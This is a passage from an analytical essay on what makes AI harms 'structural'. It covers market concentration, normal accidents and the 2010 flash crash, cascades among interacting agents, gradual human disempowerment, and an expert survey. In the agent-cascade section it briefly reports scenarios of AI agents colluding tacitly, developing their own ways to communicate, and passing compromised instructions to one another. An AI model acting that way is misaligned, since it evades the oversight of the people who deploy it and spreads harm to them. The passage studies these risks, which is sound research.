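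Open-weight models have also stayed close to the leading models. In November 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1, which most companies could use for free, had 1,267 points on the leaderboard, against 1,340 for OpenAI's best model. By the leaderboard's formula, users would prefer the OpenAI model's answer to Llama's about 60% of the time. They would prefer Llama's answer to that of the original GPT-4, then 20 months old, about 61% of the time. Epoch AI later estimated that open-weight models lag by three months, which suggests the gap has stayed small.

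Korinek and Vipra say xAI's rise to the top three within 17 months of its founding shows how contestable the market is "for someone willing to spend the requisite amounts". They understate the importance of this condition. Few people can spend what Elon Musk did, and most of the money is lost if the project fails, whereas Baumol and his colleagues had cheap, reversible entry in mind. The lead has mostly rotated among a few very well-funded companies.

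Close competition may not last either. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and earns $200 million a month above running costs until a free model catches up. Its developer needs a five-month lead to break even and loses $400 million if the lead lasts only three. Companies such as Google can cover such losses with income from other businesses, but a company that sells only models needs investors to cover them. Korinek and Vipra therefore think economies of scale could still make the market more concentrated, even though evidence from 2024 went against their original forecast.

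### Cause, harm or safeguard

Concentration can cause other harms, be a harm itself, or protect against harm. Writers often move between these claims, although they need different evidence.

*Concentration as a cause.* Vipra and Korinek worry that if many businesses build on one model, they will all inherit the same flaw. Suppose ten banks use AI to detect fraud, and each model has a 1% chance per year of having a flaw that thieves can exploit. If all ten banks share a model, there is a 1% chance that they are all exposed in the same year. If each has its own model and the flaws are independent, that chance is practically zero, but at least one bank is exposed in about 10% of years. The average number of exposed banks is the same either way, so concentration makes the harm worse only if many failures at once do more damage than the same failures spread out. That is probably true of banks,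 since customers of a failed bank can turn to another if it is still working.

A dominant supplier can also cut off its customers. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply reduced the coding tool Windsurf's direct access to its models after reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf. Windsurf could turn to other models, but it would have been in serious trouble if Anthropic had been the only supplier.

Some writers treat concentration itself as the harm. Korinek and Vipra argue that if AI could do any intellectual work, the market for it would be the whole economy, and whoever controlled it would have great political power. Herrera makes a similar argument using the political economist Susan Strange's idea of "structural power", the ability to shape the framework within which others act. A country that uses AI everywhere but controls none of the chips, cloud services or standards would lack this power,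 even if no supplier ever mistreated it.

On this view an analyst needs to show that AI increased the concentration, but not that anything else went wrong. In the cloud market, the three leaders' combined share has barely changed during the AI boom. Nvidia was already the leading designer of GPUs before the boom, and AI mainly changed how much depends on GPUs. The same question arises in American law, where the Congressional Research Service (2024) noted that it remained to be seen whether courts would treat market structure as important in its own right, as the antitrust agencies do.

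A few developers may find it easier to agree on safety precautions than many would. Economists have studied the same problem in cartels. Suppose *n* firms share a profit equally by keeping an agreement, and a firm that breaks it takes the whole profit for one round and nothing afterwards. Each firm does at least as well by keeping the agreement if the weight it puts on the next round, relative to the current one, is at least 1 − 1/*n*. This threshold rises from 0.5 for two firms to 0.75 for four and 0.9 for ten, because with more firms each has a smaller share to lose and more to gain by cheating.

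The Department of Justice warns that a merger may make it easier for the remaining firms to coordinate. Vipra and Korinek point out that AI developers could use such coordination to avoid a race, or to agree to be lenient when they test each other's models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft formed the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to cooperate on safety, and Vipra and Korinek thought it was too early to tell whether the forum would lean toward cooperation or collusion.

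Coordination among a few leaders also works only while others can't replace them, so easy entry, which protects customers from a monopoly, weakens any agreement to slow down. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, three of the companies best known for frontier models, together had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents (a unit of computing power based on an Nvidia chip) operating at the end of 2025. An agreement among those three would leave about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power outside it. Nvidia and the largest chip owners would probably be more useful parties because they are harder to replace.

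Dafoe's 2019 slides list "natural global oligopolies" among AI's political challenges, separately from the structural sources of risk, which include competitive incentives. The distinction is useful because oligopoly and competitive incentives often call for opposite remedies. An analyst can tell them apart by imagining one more competitor, as large as the others. In the example of the bank theft, if the developer skipped its tests because it feared a rival, another rival would probably make things worse, and the problem is the payoffs. If it skipped them because its customers had no alternative, another rival would help, and the problem is the structure of the market. The analyst would need to know whether customers could have switched to a safer model, and whether any had left after earlier failures.

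## Telling tightly coupled systems apart from social structure

Some failures would happen even if a company had no rivals, good rules and plenty of time, because of how the parts of a system fit together. The best-known account of them is a book by the sociologist Charles Perrow, which grew out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. As he explains in a later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, four things went wrong at once. Three had happened before, and the fourth was a fault in a newly installed safety device. The staff could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together they produced correct but misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. More than half of the core melted. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Perrow's verdict: "The system caused the accident, not the operators".

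### Complexity and coupling

Perrow, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), described systems by two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't quickly understand. For example, a chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault can turn up somewhere unexpected. In a linear system, such as an assembly line, a fault affects the next step and everyone can see why. A tightly coupled system has no slack. Steps can't wait, their order is fixed and substitutes are scarce, so a failure spreads before anyone can intervene.

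| | Linear | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| Tightly coupled | Dam: everyone understands the break, but nobody can hold back the water | Nuclear plant: faults combine in puzzling ways and spread quickly |
| Loosely coupled | Assembly line: workers can see the fault and stop the line | University: departments affect each other in odd ways, but another teacher can take the class |

Perrow held that systems that are both tightly coupled and complex will sooner or later have "normal" accidents, or system accidents. He called them normal because they come with the system, however rare they are. Careful design may not be enough to prevent them. Suppose a plant has 1,000 parts, and each is independently out of order on 1% of days. The parts form about 500,000 pairs. If the designers have thought through 99.9% of the pairs, about 500 remain, and both parts of some unexamined pair will be out of order on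 the same day about 18 times a year. If one in a hundred of those combinations is dangerous, the operators will face a dangerous one every five or six years on average. Adding 100 safety devices would create about 105,000 more pairs to examine.

Perrow argued that management can't easily solve the problem either. Tight coupling requires quick decisions from the top, where someone can see the whole system, while complexity requires the people closest to a fault to use their own judgment. He concluded that society should abandon, shrink or redesign some of the systems that could kill hundreds of people at once.

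Perrow did not count the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger or the Exxon Valdez oil spill as normal accidents, because he thought people had made large, avoidable mistakes. A writer who calls any big AI failure a "normal accident" is using the term much more loosely than he did.

### High reliability and nuclear weapons

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others replied by studying organizations that handle dangerous technology with few accidents, including air traffic control and American aircraft carriers. They credited this record to constant training, a high priority on safety, learning from mistakes, backup systems, and front-line staff who are allowed to act on their own judgment. They argued that an organization with these features could avoid system accidents.

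In 1993 the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the American nuclear arsenal. The case seemed to favor the optimists, since no accident had ever caused a nuclear explosion. According to a review of his book, *The Limits of Safety*, his cases included the Cuban missile crisis, false warnings at the air defense command NORAD, and the crash of a B-52 bomber near Thule in Greenland. During the missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder and shot at it. The resulting alarm was wired wrongly at an airfield in Wisconsin and sent pilots running to fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them before they took off.

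At Thule, the Air Force kept a bomber flying near the base's early-warning radar as a backup, so that its crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the station. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles away. If it had hit the station and one of its bombs had exploded, commanders would have seen something very like a Soviet attack.

Borrie (2014), in *A Limit to Safety*, reports Sagan's conclusion that the nuclear weapons complex had all the characteristics Perrow's theory predicts, including faulty reporting and goals that compete with safety. The evidence can also be read as counting against the theory, because none of these incidents ended in an explosion. Some of the evidence is about budgets and rewards rather than coupling. Borrie describes how the Air Force resisted extra safety devices in the 1970s because it wanted to spend the money on new weapons. Such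 resistance would have been just as dangerous in a simple system. Perrow welcomed Sagan's emphasis on group interests as an addition to his own theory, which made the theory more realistic but harder to separate from a theory of incentives.

### Classifying designs instead of industries

Nancy Leveson thinks both schools classify systems badly. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) object that Perrow gave whole industries one place on his chart, although engineers choose how tightly to couple each design. For example, he put space missions in the dangerous cell for complex, tightly coupled systems, but spacecraft designers use conservative, loosely coupled designs. Leveson and her colleagues add that the chart doesn't match the accident record, since commercial aircraft are in the same cell but rarely crash, while mining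 ranks low and has always been dangerous. They also quote a footnote where Perrow admits that he may have inferred a system's coupling from how often it had accidents, which would make his argument circular.

The point about accident rates is weaker than the others. Perrow expected most accidents everywhere to come from the failure of single components, so a high total in mining doesn't contradict him. To test his theory, a researcher would have to count only accidents in which several failures interacted. Leveson and colleagues also offer refineries and chemical plants as dangerous examples of "manufacturing", but Perrow classed chemical plants as complex and tightly coupled. On the charge of circularity, he later cited a study by Wolf and Berniker that measured complexity and coupling in the petroleum industry and supported his theory.

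Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that accidents in tightly coupled systems are not inevitable. Perrow, they say, considered only redundancy as a remedy, when engineers can also use safer materials, remove needless complexity or loosen the coupling. The optimists' best example of a safe system is air traffic control. Dulac, Marais and Leveson argue that it is safe because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft well apart, which gives controllers time to correct a mistake. Perrow agreed that separation rules had loosened the coupling. Neither side treats coupling as a fixed property of a technology, so an analyst can ask what would have happened under a different design.

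### The flash crash of 2010

On May 6, 2010, American share indexes, already down more than 4%, fell another 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast, according to the official summary reproduced in *Flash Crash report released* (2010). CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the findings of the two market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, to September 2010.

The flash crash began in E-Mini futures, contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 index. Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas, wanted to sell 75,000 of them, worth about $4 billion, to protect its investments. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time, according to an extract in Mother Jones (2010). Many of the later figures come from FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

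| Time that afternoon | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | Futures fall about 3%; traders who profit from price gaps buy futures and sell shares, which spreads the fall to the stock market |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders, whose computers hold contracts very briefly, trade over 27,000 contracts but keep only about 200 more than they started with |
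| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computers halt the futures for five seconds, and the price begins to recover |
| By about 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

Nobody planned the interaction between the 9% rule and the fast traders. Selling in proportion to volume looks prudent because high volume normally means there are plenty of buyers, but these traders were passing the same contracts back and forth. Their 27,000 trades alone would have made the program sell about 2,400 more contracts in the next minute, although the traders had absorbed only about 200.

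In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that high-frequency traders didn't trigger the crash but made it worse. In the published version, they found that the most active of these traders had not changed their trading pattern as prices fell. The harm therefore came partly from firms trading as they usually did.

CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010) wrote in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit". The exchange's operator objected to blaming the sale, which it said was only 1.3% of the day's futures volume. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the market that day and on others by placing large orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty, but researchers disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash.

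The best clue to the cause is that the same fund had sold a similar number of contracts some months earlier without a crash. Its motive was much the same, but its selling methods in the earlier sale took account of price and time as well as volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. The comparison isn't perfect, because traders were unusually nervous on May 6.

### Cascades among AI agents

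Matthijs Maas, a scholar of technology governance, applied Perrow's theory to AI in a 2018 paper on regulating for "normal AI accidents". In a 2019 article on arms control, he argued that many military uses of AI would remain susceptible to such accidents, making promises of "meaningful human control" largely inadequate. For example, a person with ten seconds to overrule a system she can't follow has little control over it. Maas argued mainly by analogy with older technologies such as nuclear weapons. More recent work examines AI agents that act on one another's output.

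Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, constructed two scenarios, a smart electricity grid and a welfare system, and looked for harmful patterns that no single agent would produce. In the grid they identified herding among trading agents, tacit collusion, chaotic prices, and agents developing their own ways to communicate. In the welfare system they identified implicit social scoring. The method shows what might happen but not how likely it is. The patterns also differ in kind. Herding could cause a blackout before anyone reacts, whereas collusion depends on the agents' payoffs. Social scoring could continue for years even though officials had time to stop it.

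*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) uses mathematical models to show that when many agents run on the same underlying model, a fault in that model creates a minimum level of risk that remains however many agents there are. It also shows that contagion between agents has a threshold. In a simple version, suppose a compromised agent sends a bad instruction to ten others, and each acts on it 8% of the time. On average, that agent compromises 0.8 others, those compromise 0.64 more, and so on, for a total of five including the first. At 9.5%, the average total is twenty. Above 10%, the fault can spread until it runs out of agents. Cutting each agent's contacts from ten to five would bring even a 12% rate well below the threshold.

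Nagaraj and Lee also conclude that monitoring agents while they run can't prevent an irreversible disaster, so only measures taken beforehand will help. This assumes that a reviewer can't intercept the irreversible action, which would be false for a bank that holds large payments for an hour before sending them. They use illustrative numbers and describe calibrating the models to real deployments as an open problem.

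*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts deployments by who governs the agents: one organization, several under agreed rules, or nobody in particular. It associates misaligned incentives with the second setting, where each organization loses control over the whole. The distinction is useful because if agents that all belong to one company fail in the same way as agents from rival companies, competition between the owners can't be the main explanation.

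An analyst also needs to show that the systems are tightly coupled. Perrow feared failures around the world when computers reached the year 2000. Afterwards he noted that many systems had failed but the failures had stayed isolated, and that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought.

### Would better incentives have prevented it?

Coupling is easy to confuse with social structure because looking for one person to blame tends to fail in both cases, and writers describe both with words such as "system" and "cascade". Kilian's definition, which draws on complex systems, covers both, and so does much writing on "systemic" risk. The single-actor test doesn't reliably separate them either. Preventing any one of the four failures at Three Mile Island would have prevented that accident, so the accident fails the test, but the risk passes because the danger of some other combination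 of failures would have remained.

A better test is whether the harm would remain if only the incentives changed, and whether it would remain if only the design changed. Perrow didn't put it this way, but his theory implies that the quintessential system accident would remain if only the incentives changed, because he says it happens without production pressure, when nobody has done anything seriously wrong.

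| New incentives, same design | Same incentives, new design | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Harm remains | Harm disappears | Coupling |
| Harm disappears | Harm remains | Incentives |
| Harm disappears | Harm disappears | Both were necessary |
| Harm remains | Harm remains | Something else, such as a missing rule |

Suppose 200 retailers use AI agents to reorder stock. To guard against shortages, each agent updates its order every minute to 20% more than the others have just ordered. After a false report of a shortage, orders grow sixfold in ten minutes. The same thing would happen if a single owner with no competitors took over all the shops and kept the agents. If the agents updated once a day, orders would have risen by only 20% by the next morning, when a buyer could phone the supplier and learn that the report was false. The cause is the tight coupling between the agents, so fining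 the retailers would help only if it led them to change the agents.

Now suppose the retailers had installed untested agents because each feared that its rivals would cut prices first, and the agents often ordered spoiled food. Making the agents update once a day wouldn't get the retailers to test them, but liability for the spoiled food might.

### When competition tightens the coupling

The test is harder to apply when incentives produced the design. Perrow traced many risky systems to such incentives. He wrote that American utilities scaled up a navy reactor design to an unsafe size to save money, while Canada's reactors were reportedly more forgiving but much less efficient. He blamed competition, privatization and weak regulation for pressure to run systems hotter, faster and bigger, and he also blamed elites who impose risks on others. Nagaraj and Lee model a similar problem, in which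 each firm spends too little on prevention because part of the benefit goes to the other firms its agents could infect.

The answer therefore depends on the time period. Over one afternoon the design is fixed, and changing what the traders wanted would have done little to stop programs that were already running. Over ten years, competition for speed helps to determine which programs firms build. An analyst can apply the test separately to the accident and to the choice of design. She might find that competition led firms to build the tightly coupled system that caused the accident, which would give her reason to recommend both kinds of remedy. Perrow recommended both, proposing that operators loosen the coupling of risky systems and bear the full cost of their accidents.

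Stock exchanges needed both. During the flash crash, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares, but orders could go to other exchanges that hadn't slowed. An exchange that pauses alone also risks losing business. In June 2010 the SEC approved pauses that stop trading in a share on every exchange at once, which loosened the coupling without putting any one exchange at a disadvantage. On August 24, 2015, exchanges halted trading nearly 1,300 times under a later version of these rules. Many of the halts were in funds that hold baskets of shares, and some traders complained that the pauses had made it harder to bring the funds' prices back into line with the value of the shares they held.

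## Sorting the same eight AI harms under each meaning

The six meanings are easiest to compare when applied to the same list of harms. Writers have called seven of the eight harms below structural. The eighth, a lone attacker who uses AI, is a control because it is the plainest kind of misuse. A meaning that counts it as structural is probably too loose.

"Yes" means the harm passes the test in its usual form. "Disputed" means the answer depends on facts that vary from case to case, or on a point that scholars disagree about. In the Waltzian column, a harm needs to pass only one of two checks, the one for anarchy or the one for the distribution of power.

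| Harm | Waltzian | Payoffs | Offense-defense | Rules | Market | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe release under competition | Disputed | Yes | No | Disputed | Disputed | No |
| Insecure second-strike forces | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | No | Disputed |
| Sudden power shift to one state | Yes | Yes | No | Disputed | No | No |
| Market held by a few firms | No | Disputed | No | No | Yes | No |
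| Erosion of privacy under weak rules | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Cascade among interacting agents | No | Disputed | No | No | Disputed | Yes |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Disputed | Yes | No | Disputed | Disputed | No |
| Lone attacker using AI (control) | No | No | Disputed | No | No | No |
| **Number that pass** | 2 to 4 | 5 to 7 | 0 to 2 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 2 |

The lower number in the last row counts only the "yes" cells, and the higher one adds the disputed cells.

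### The cells that are hard to fill

An unsafe release passes Waltz's test only if the rival developers answer to rival governments. The rules cell is disputed because the Illinois law is too new for anyone to know whether developers behave better under such a law. The market cell depends on whether customers could have switched to a safer model.

Insecure second-strike forces pass the offense-defense test for Jervis, but Glaser and Kaufmann would class the danger separately, as a first-strike advantage. The coupling cell is "yes" only if the threatened country plans to launch as soon as its radars show an attack, because a false alarm could then start a war that neither side wanted.

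A power shift is hard to classify only when "structure" means rules, because Keohane and Mearsheimer would disagree about whether a treaty could hold back the leading state.

The classification of concentrated markets under payoffs is disputed because Zwetsloot and Dafoe explained them by increasing returns to scale, which an economist would put in the market column as a barrier to entry. Increasing returns don't give firms an incentive to act in ways that lead to a result they would all regret, so the explanation looks more like a claim about market structure.

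A cascade among agents passes the payoffs test only if we are asking why companies built such fast systems. It passes the market test if the agents all run on one company's model and share its faults. But a cascade can also happen without a shared model, as in the flash crash of 2010, which spread among programs that different firms had written.

The single-actor test alone does not exclude the control, lone attackers. Suppose AI raises the number of people willing and able to cause mass casualties from 5 to 50, and each has a 2% chance a year of succeeding. The chance of at least one attack in a year rises from about 10% to about 64%. Arresting one of the fifty lowers it only to about 63%, so the risk passes the test and would count as structural if no other test were applied.

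The payoffs test works better because it applies only to choices that depend on what others choose, and none of the fifty people attacks because he fears that another will. A thief would be a harder case, since AI might make unprofitable fraud profitable. The offense-defense cell remains disputed because AI has made the attack easier, but a lone attacker doesn't create a security dilemma.

### Gradual disempowerment

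*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, David Krueger and others, makes the fullest argument that AI could harm humanity by replacing human labor. Earlier accounts of catastrophe usually involved an AI system seizing control, but this one requires neither a sudden jump in capability nor a system that turns against its makers.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well for two reasons: people steer them deliberately by voting, buying and campaigning, and these systems need people. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and cultures need people to invent ideas and pass them on. An institution that needs people has some reason to treat them well even when nobody forces it to.

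AI removes that reason wherever it can do the work instead. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, summarizes how the paper applies this to three domains. In the economy, people lose their jobs and their part in business decisions. In culture, AI-generated material takes over, and some of it may exploit human weaknesses. In politics, the state becomes an effective bureaucracy run by AI, with little room for democratic participation.

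The losses reinforce one another. Companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying and on shaping opinion, and looser laws and friendlier opinion then speed up the replacement of people. By the time most people object, they may have lost the means to do anything about it. Suppose workers' incomes provide 60% of a government's annual revenue, so that a month-long general strike costs it 5% of that revenue. If AI companies come to provide most of the revenue and workers only 6%, the same strike costs the government 0.5%, and it has much less reason to listen. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this loss of influence could become permanent, which they count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody intends it.

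The argument passes the payoffs test fairly easily. If a company pays a clerk $50,000 a year and AI can do the job for $5,000, AI has changed the payoff from replacing the clerk, and a company that keeps its clerks will struggle to compete with those that don't. But this may not be a prisoner's dilemma. If the owners of all the companies gain while workers lose, the owners don't want an agreement to stop replacing workers. It becomes a prisoner's dilemma among the owners only if they too eventually lose control, as Kulveit and colleagues expect.

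In a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's co-authors says that even perfectly loyal AI representatives for every person might not solve collective action problems, but is not certain. It is unclear whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter together. For example, if several towns in an arms race each had an AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate an end to it, or they might race to make binding threats before the others could.

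The case is disputed under Waltz's definition. Competition between states probably speeds up the process, since a government that kept human officials and soldiers could fall behind one that replaced them. But companies would replace workers under a world government too, and a world government that no longer needed its citizens might be no more responsive to them than a national one.

The rules cell is awkward because votes, taxes and property rights could all stay in force while people's influence shrank. People would lose their usefulness, which North wouldn't have called an institution. Still, laws could slow the process, for instance by requiring human judges. The harm fails the coupling test because a change that takes decades gives people time to step in. Under the definition that Shah and colleagues use, the same slowness helps the harm qualify.

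*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, non-linear and caused by many agents. Its definition is closer to an account by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until one event causes a collapse. That event might pass the coupling test. The paper's worked example, though, follows Kulveit and colleagues, with AI displacing people until they can't afford basic needs. The paper concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen downstream, by controlling how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

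### What the critics dispute

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson guesses that these risks are a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad in itself, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and refusing to hand control to an aligned AI system could be a serious mistake. He also asks why people couldn't deal with the problems as they emerge.

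The estimate is a guess, but it makes it harder to call the harm structural. In the online debate over the paper, critics argued that convincing versions of the harm require either AI systems that don't do what their owners want or a few people who control systems that do. If they are right, the harm comes partly from technical failure or concentrated power, and the market cell should be "yes".

Defenders reply that an AI system can be aligned with the wrong thing. A tax office's AI would serve the tax office, which isn't the same as serving taxpayers or even the minister in charge. They point out that Britain still collects taxes in the king's name although he has no say over the money. A critic answered that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I was beheaded after a civil war, and James II fled when an army landed to depose him. The history supports the defenders' point that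 formal power can outlast real control, but also the critics' point that rulers don't give up that control quietly.

Jedlička makes the critics' point more generally. He argues that the gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but none that would slow or reverse the decline. Societies in these scenarios slide toward disaster "without meaningful opposition", although past technologies have provoked strikes, new laws and political movements. Jedlička also thinks the greatest upheaval might come before advanced AI arrives, if enough people act on the expectation of it. He calls this a "social singularity", and it resembles a bank run.

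His criticism is strongest for the early years, when workers can still strike and governments still need their taxes. It is weaker for the later stages, because Kulveit and colleagues predict that opposition will lose its leverage, and examples of successful resistance by people whose labor was still needed can't refute that prediction. Much therefore depends on whether people notice and organize before they lose that leverage, and neither side has evidence that settles this.

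### How many harms are structural?

If "structure" means payoffs, most of the list is structural, since five of the eight harms clearly pass. The rules meaning would also reach five, but only if every disputed cell counted as a yes, and no other meaning has more than four. Seven harms pass at least one of the six tests, and none passes all six. Few harms pass the offense-defense test, partly because the list omits its clearest case, the race among states to break into each other's networks.

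The share also depends on how the list divides up harms. Splitting the lone attacker entry into a poisoning, a bombing and an attack on a power grid would bring the list to ten harms. Five would still pass the payoffs test, but they would be half the list instead of most of it.

Adding up the columns doesn't help either, because insecure second-strike forces, power shifts and lost privacy each pass two tests and are counted twice. The table therefore has ten "yes" cells for seven harms. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* raises the same kind of problem about dividing risk between causes.

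The number of structural harms changes again if the definition includes a condition on intent. Clarke and Whittlestone say that four harms close to those on this list can occur without malice or incompetence: insecure second-strike forces, lost privacy, monopolies and a gradual handover of control to AI under competitive pressure. A writer who used "structural" only for such harms might leave out an unsafe release because it usually involves recklessness, even though it is a standard example of a risk that competition makes worse.

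Claims like Krueger's, that most *existential* risk is structural, depend on how likely each harm is to end in catastrophe, so counting the harms classed as structural can't test them. Testing them would require a probability for each harm and a rule for harms with several causes.

### What 272 experts thought of these harms

The survey by Saeri and colleagues comes closest to supplying probabilities. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025. Each expert rated only the kinds of AI risk they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each of the 24 kinds.

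Each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that each risk might cause over the next five years. They did this once for a "business as usual" scenario with no new safeguards, and again for one in which governments and organizations make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

| Harm on the list | Closest entry in the survey | Experts in that field | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With cost-effective safeguards |
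|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe release under competition | Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Market held by a few firms | Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Inequality and unemployment | 66 | Over 10% | 11% |
| Lone attacker using AI | Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |

The experts therefore gave high ratings to the harms that qualify as structural, but they gave the control the highest figure in the table. The differences are too small to support a ranking. The 95% intervals for competitive dynamics (12.0% to 21.6%) and for weapons and cyberattacks (15.1% to 27.5%) overlap, and both entries had the same average severity, 3.49 out of 5. The entries also match the eight harms only roughly. "Weapons and cyberattacks" includes governments' weapons programs as well as lone attackers, and "power centralization" covers the unequal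 sharing of benefits.

Safeguards cut the experts' figure for competitive dynamics by more than half, but their figure for power centralization by only about two-fifths. If the experts are right, bad incentives may be easier to fix than concentrated power. But the survey described the safeguards in a single sentence, so the experts may have had very different policies in mind.

The survey has no separate entries for the two harms that clearly pass Waltz's test, insecure second-strike forces and a sudden power shift, so it can't show how experts rate AI risks that are structural in the international relations sense.

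A financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as a "catastrophe". That is roughly 0.1% of the world's annual output, so an expert thinking mainly of money could give a much higher probability than one thinking of deaths. Saeri and colleagues add that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with a good record do. When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, weapons and cyberattacks came top with only 26.8%, ahead of power centralization with 23.5%.

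MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the survey for general readers, groups competition between companies or countries, the replacement of human labor, and market concentration as "structural dynamics". These three fall in different columns of the table, and a government would need several policies to act on all three at once.

### Three harms and their remedies

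| Meaning | Unsafe release under competition | Insecure second-strike forces | Gradual loss of human influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waltzian | A treaty with the rival state and some means of enforcing it | Helping the weaker side keep a force that can retaliate | An agreement among states to limit how fast they replace soldiers and officials |
| Payoffs | Liability, or a verified pact to wait | Fewer warheads on each missile, so that one hit destroys less | A tax that makes AI labor less of a bargain |
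| Offense-defense | Doesn't apply | More mobile launchers, better decoys, limits on missile defense | Doesn't apply |
| Rules | Mandatory testing before release | A ban on letting AI order a launch | A right to a decision by a human official |
| Market | Safer competitors that customers can switch to | Doesn't apply | Wider ownership of AI companies |
| Coupling | Doesn't apply | More time between a warning and a launch | Doesn't apply |

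For the unsafe release, requiring testing is a safer choice than bringing in a new competitor, because testing would help whether the developers were racing or their customers were unable to switch. It would help much less if the main rival were abroad and outside the law's reach.

Remedies for insecure nuclear forces can also conflict. Storing warheads away from their missiles would give leaders hours to discover that an alarm was false, but it would concentrate the warheads in a few depots that an attacker could find and destroy. A government worried about coupling would choose storage, while one worried about a first strike would spread the missiles out and keep them ready.

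A remedy for gradual loss of influence can relieve the symptom while deepening the cause. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. That would prevent poverty and might satisfy someone who worries mainly about lost wages. But in Kulveit and colleagues' view, citizens would then depend entirely on a state that no longer depended on them. Giving citizens shares in AI companies has a similar weakness, because shares have value only while the state protects property rights. A right to a human decision would preserve some influence directly, but it would be expensive, and a country that adopted it alone might fall behind.

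### A checklist for structural claims

1. Name the harm, the people it affects and the period in question.
2. State the claim without the word "structural". "Developers lose customers if they wait" is a claim that someone can check.
3. Say what AI changed, such as a cost, a ranking of states or the speed of a system. If AI changed nothing in the structure, it may have caused the harm in some other way.
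4. Decide whether the claim explains an outcome or one actor's choice, and use evidence of the same kind.
5. Say what would prove the claim wrong. If the blame falls on competition, for example, the harm should shrink when competition does.
6. Try the same reasoning on a lone attacker. If he comes out as structural too, tighten the definition.
7. Check that the proposed remedy changes the thing the claim blames.
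8. If the claim gives a share, such as "most AI risk", ask for the list of harms, the weight of each, and the rule for harms with more than one cause.
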